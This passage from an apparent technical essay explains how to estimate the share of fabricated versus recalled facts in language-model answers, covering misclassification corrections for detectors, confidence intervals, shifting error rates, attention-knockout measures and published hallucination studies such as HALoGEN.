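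Suppose an answer contains 40 entities and no supplied text. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 flags 12 of them, or 30%:

p = (0.30 − 0.16) ÷ (0.80 − 0.16) = 0.14 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.22

On average, this detector would flag 16% of the entities in an answer if none were fabricated and 80% if all were. A flagged share of 30% is 14/64 of the way from 16% to 80%, so the corrected estimate is about 9 fabricated entities instead of 12, and the recall ratio R is about 0.78. The formula doesn't identify which entities are fabricated.

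Uncorrected counts overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the error rates above, the overestimate becomes an underestimate once the true share exceeds about 44%.

The formula can also give impossible results. If the detector had flagged only 4 of the 40 entities, the estimate would be −9%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result can mean the error rates are wrong for the data. With 40 entities, though, it could easily be chance. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero. The formula can't help if a weak detector flags nothing, which happened with one of the systems in *Catching One in Five*.

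### One answer or many

An estimate of 22% from a single answer is very imprecise. If the error rates are known exactly and the units are independent, the standard error is:

√(f × (1 − f) ÷ n) ÷ (s − q)

For n = 40, this is 0.072 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.11. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true share could be from 0 to about 44%.

That interval treats the 40 entities as a sample of what the model would write on similar questions. For the share of fabrications among these 40 alone, the detector's mistakes are the only source of uncertainty, but the range is still about 4% to 40%. Estimating the model's overall rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 790 entities, or 20 answers of this length.

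With 4,000 entities and the same share of flags, the interval shrinks to between 20% and 24%. This again assumes independent units and known error rates, and relaxing either assumption widens it:

| 4,000 entities, 30% flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Independent entities, known error rates | 20–24% |
| 100 answers of 40 entities, with a correlation of 0.1 between flags in the same answer | 17–27% |
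| Independent entities, error rates estimated from 100 fabricated and 100 recalled entities | 12–31% |

Entities in the same answer are rarely independent, because a model that knows little about a subject will probably fabricate several details about it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with comments on scientific papers by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole papers, instead of individual pairs of comments, and recalculating the estimate each time. The same method would work here if whole answers were drawn instead of individual entities.

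More answers would barely narrow the last interval in the table, since most of its width comes from uncertainty about the error rates. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's error rates lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with no infections. About 80% of the variance came from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

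The false-positive rate is also the main source of uncertainty in the last row of the table. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, then doing more of the checks where they reduce the uncertainty most. Here, checking 150 recalled entities and 50 fabricated ones would narrow the interval slightly, to 13–30%.

These checks require units already known to be recalled or fabricated. If researchers check only whether each unit is true, the formula estimates the share of false units instead of the share of fabricated ones. Faulty labels, like some of those used to train probes, would distort the estimate further.

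### When the error rates change

Suppose the 40 entities concern a new subject, on which the detector's sensitivity is really 0.50. The same 12 flags now imply a much higher share:

p = (0.30 − 0.16) ÷ (0.50 − 0.16) = 0.14 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.41

Nothing in the flags shows that the sensitivity has changed. Probes often lose accuracy on new data, so a change of this size is plausible.

A detector's sensitivity can change with the mix of fabrications, even if it flags each kind at the same rate. For example, the version of Llama-3-8B that Cheang and colleagues trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new ones but 28% of associated ones. If each refusal counts as a flag, its overall sensitivity would be about 81% for the least popular people in the data and about 66% for the most popular, because associated hallucinations make up more of the errors about popular people.

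Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with seven uncertainty-based detectors. On average, the detectors missed 34% of the confident errors that no rewording had corrected. When the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", it did so instead of making some of those errors. The detectors missed 50% of the errors that remained.

Error rates also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured s − q, the divisor in the correction, for AI judges marking answers to biology questions. For one judge, it was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.18 makes any error in the flagged share more than five times as large. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the wrong conclusion about which was more accurate, and the confidence interval did not indicate the mistake.

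When fabrications are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the detector in the example flagged 17.3% of entities, the corrected share would be 2%. If its false-positive rate were 0.17 instead of 0.16, the share would be 0.5%, and if it were 0.15, the share would be 3.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same difficulty in estimating how much online content breaks a platform's rules. It recommends measuring error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the main data. For language models, that would mean checking some answers from the same model, on the same subjects and with the same kind of prompt.

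### Recall and accuracy in Llama-3-8B

A recall ratio can differ from accuracy even without any errors in detection. The counts for Llama-3-8B from Cheang and colleagues give an example. If the model recalled every correct answer, the share resting on stored associations is the correct answers plus the associated hallucinations, divided by all answers:

(3,506 + 1,406) ÷ 12,293 ≈ 40%

Only 28.5% of the answers are correct. Counting associated hallucinations as fabrications, as under the strict definition, would bring the recalled share back to 28.5%.

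The 40% also depends on applying the cut-off for dependence on the subject only to wrong answers. The last row of the table shows the result if the cut-off applied to every answer and half of the correct ones fell below it.

| Share of answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.5% | 27.3% |
| Correct or associated | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Above the cut-off, if half of the correct answers are | 25.7% | 24.1% |

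It is hard to say how many correct answers the models recalled rather than guessed. Cheang and colleagues required only one correct answer, so a lucky guess could pass. Calderon and colleagues' results seem to leave little room for guessing, since fewer than 0.5% of facts were ones that a model knew without reasoning first but had not encoded. However, their four-question test would exclude most lucky guesses.

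The choice of questions matters even more. Correct answers and associated hallucinations add up to 6% for the least popular people and 66% for the most popular, so the 40% depends as much on this set of questions as on Llama.

### Recall and guessing in one token

Dividing an answer into smaller units can separate some mixtures of recall and guessing. If a model recalls a surname and guesses the first name, each name can be counted separately. But even a single token can draw on both recall and guessing.

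Suppose a model has stored only that a writer was born in summer, and it answers "July". The stored fact narrows twelve months to three, and the model guesses among those. Information is usually measured on a logarithmic scale, so the stored fact supplied ln 4 ÷ ln 12, or 56%, of the information needed to choose a month. Under the strict definition, however, "July" is a fabrication, because nothing the model has stored supports that month over June or August.

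If a probe is well calibrated, about half of the tokens it scores at 0.5 are fabricated. Each of those tokens could still be entirely recalled or entirely made up, so the score doesn't measure a mixture of recall and fabrication within a token.

The model's own arithmetic doesn't provide a unique split either. In the earlier example about the Colosseum, the subject gave 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation gave 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain". The model converts the totals into probabilities with an exponential function. If these three words are the only options, "Italy" gets a probability of 0.84, which falls to 0.47 without the subject's contribution. The subject's share of the answer then depends on the measure:

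| Measure | Share due to the subject |
|---|---|
| Points for "Italy" | 60% |
| Fall in the probability of "Italy" without the subject | 45% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, as a share of its maximum | 20% |

All three percentages describe the same calculation, but they differ because the exponential function makes the effect of one contribution depend on the others. Adding the subject's contribution raises the probability by 38 points if the relation's contribution is already included, but by only 15 points if it isn't.

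Attention knockout produces graded measures like the last two in the table. They measure how far an answer depends on the subject, which isn't the same as how much of it the model recalled. Suppose a model recalls two mothers' names, Mary and Brunhilde, and gives each a probability of 0.9. Blocking attention to the subject might lower Mary's probability only to 0.5, a fall of 44%, because Mary is a common guess, while Brunhilde's might fall almost to zero.

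Saynova and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show a similar problem. Probability fell by an average of 40% for guesses, but a mixture of exact recall (an 80% fall) and a shortcut (little or no fall) could produce the same figure. A scale that set guesses at 0 and exact recall at 1 would put shortcuts at about −1.

Blocking the other tokens in the prompt, which express the relation, doesn't solve this. It lowered the probability by about 50% both for guesses and for ordinary text whose next word wasn't a fact, and by 15 to 45% for exact recall. Saynova and colleagues also report that their results varied with how probable the model's prediction was. Knockout could still help sort large sets of answers into groups, but there is no basis for reading a 40% fall as "40% recalled".

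### Published estimates

No published study appears to have estimated the ratio of recalled to fabricated content in ordinary answers from a model's internal activity and then checked the estimate against answers of known origin. Cheang and colleagues' counts are probably the closest, but they cover only short answers to four types of question and don't separate lucky guesses from recall. Gottesman and Geva used hidden states to predict the proportion of claims in a biography that are true, which measures accuracy rather than recall.

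Other researchers have estimated related proportions without reading hidden states. Kim and colleagues divided the wrong answers of two models by whether any change of wording, instructions or decoding settings produced the right answer:

| Wrong answers | Answer-only instructions | With an instruction allowing "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by at least one change | 62% | 64% |
| Never corrected, always confident | 36% | 4% |
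| Never corrected, sometimes uncertain | 2% | 32% |

The share of errors that were never corrected barely changed, at 38% and 36%. But counting only the confident errors as fabrications would cut the estimate from 36% to 4%, even though the models' stored knowledge was the same.

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) estimates a hallucination rate from the probabilities a model gives to possible responses. It covers tasks the model learns from examples in the prompt, and it doesn't address whether an answer came from memory.

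*HALoGEN* (2025) splits answers from 14 models into small facts and checks each one with a program or an outside source. It reports that 13% of the facts in GPT-4's biographies were unsupported. It averages the unsupported share across answers, so short answers count as much as long ones. If one answer has 1 unsupported fact out of 2 and another has 2 out of 40, this method gives 27.5%, while pooling all 42 facts gives 7%. A recall ratio would also require a choice between averaging across answers and pooling the facts.

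HALoGEN also searched training text for the sources of false statements. OLMo, a model with public training data, named 73 software packages that don't exist, and 28 of those names (38%) appeared in its training data. Some were real names in another setting, such as a file inside someone's own project. The model may have recalled these names and used them in the wrong place, although their presence in the training data doesn't prove it. When OLMo and two Llama models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared together in any document the researchers searched, so those meetings are much more likely to be fabrications. For the Llama models, the researchers had to search a public collection of web text instead of the actual training data.
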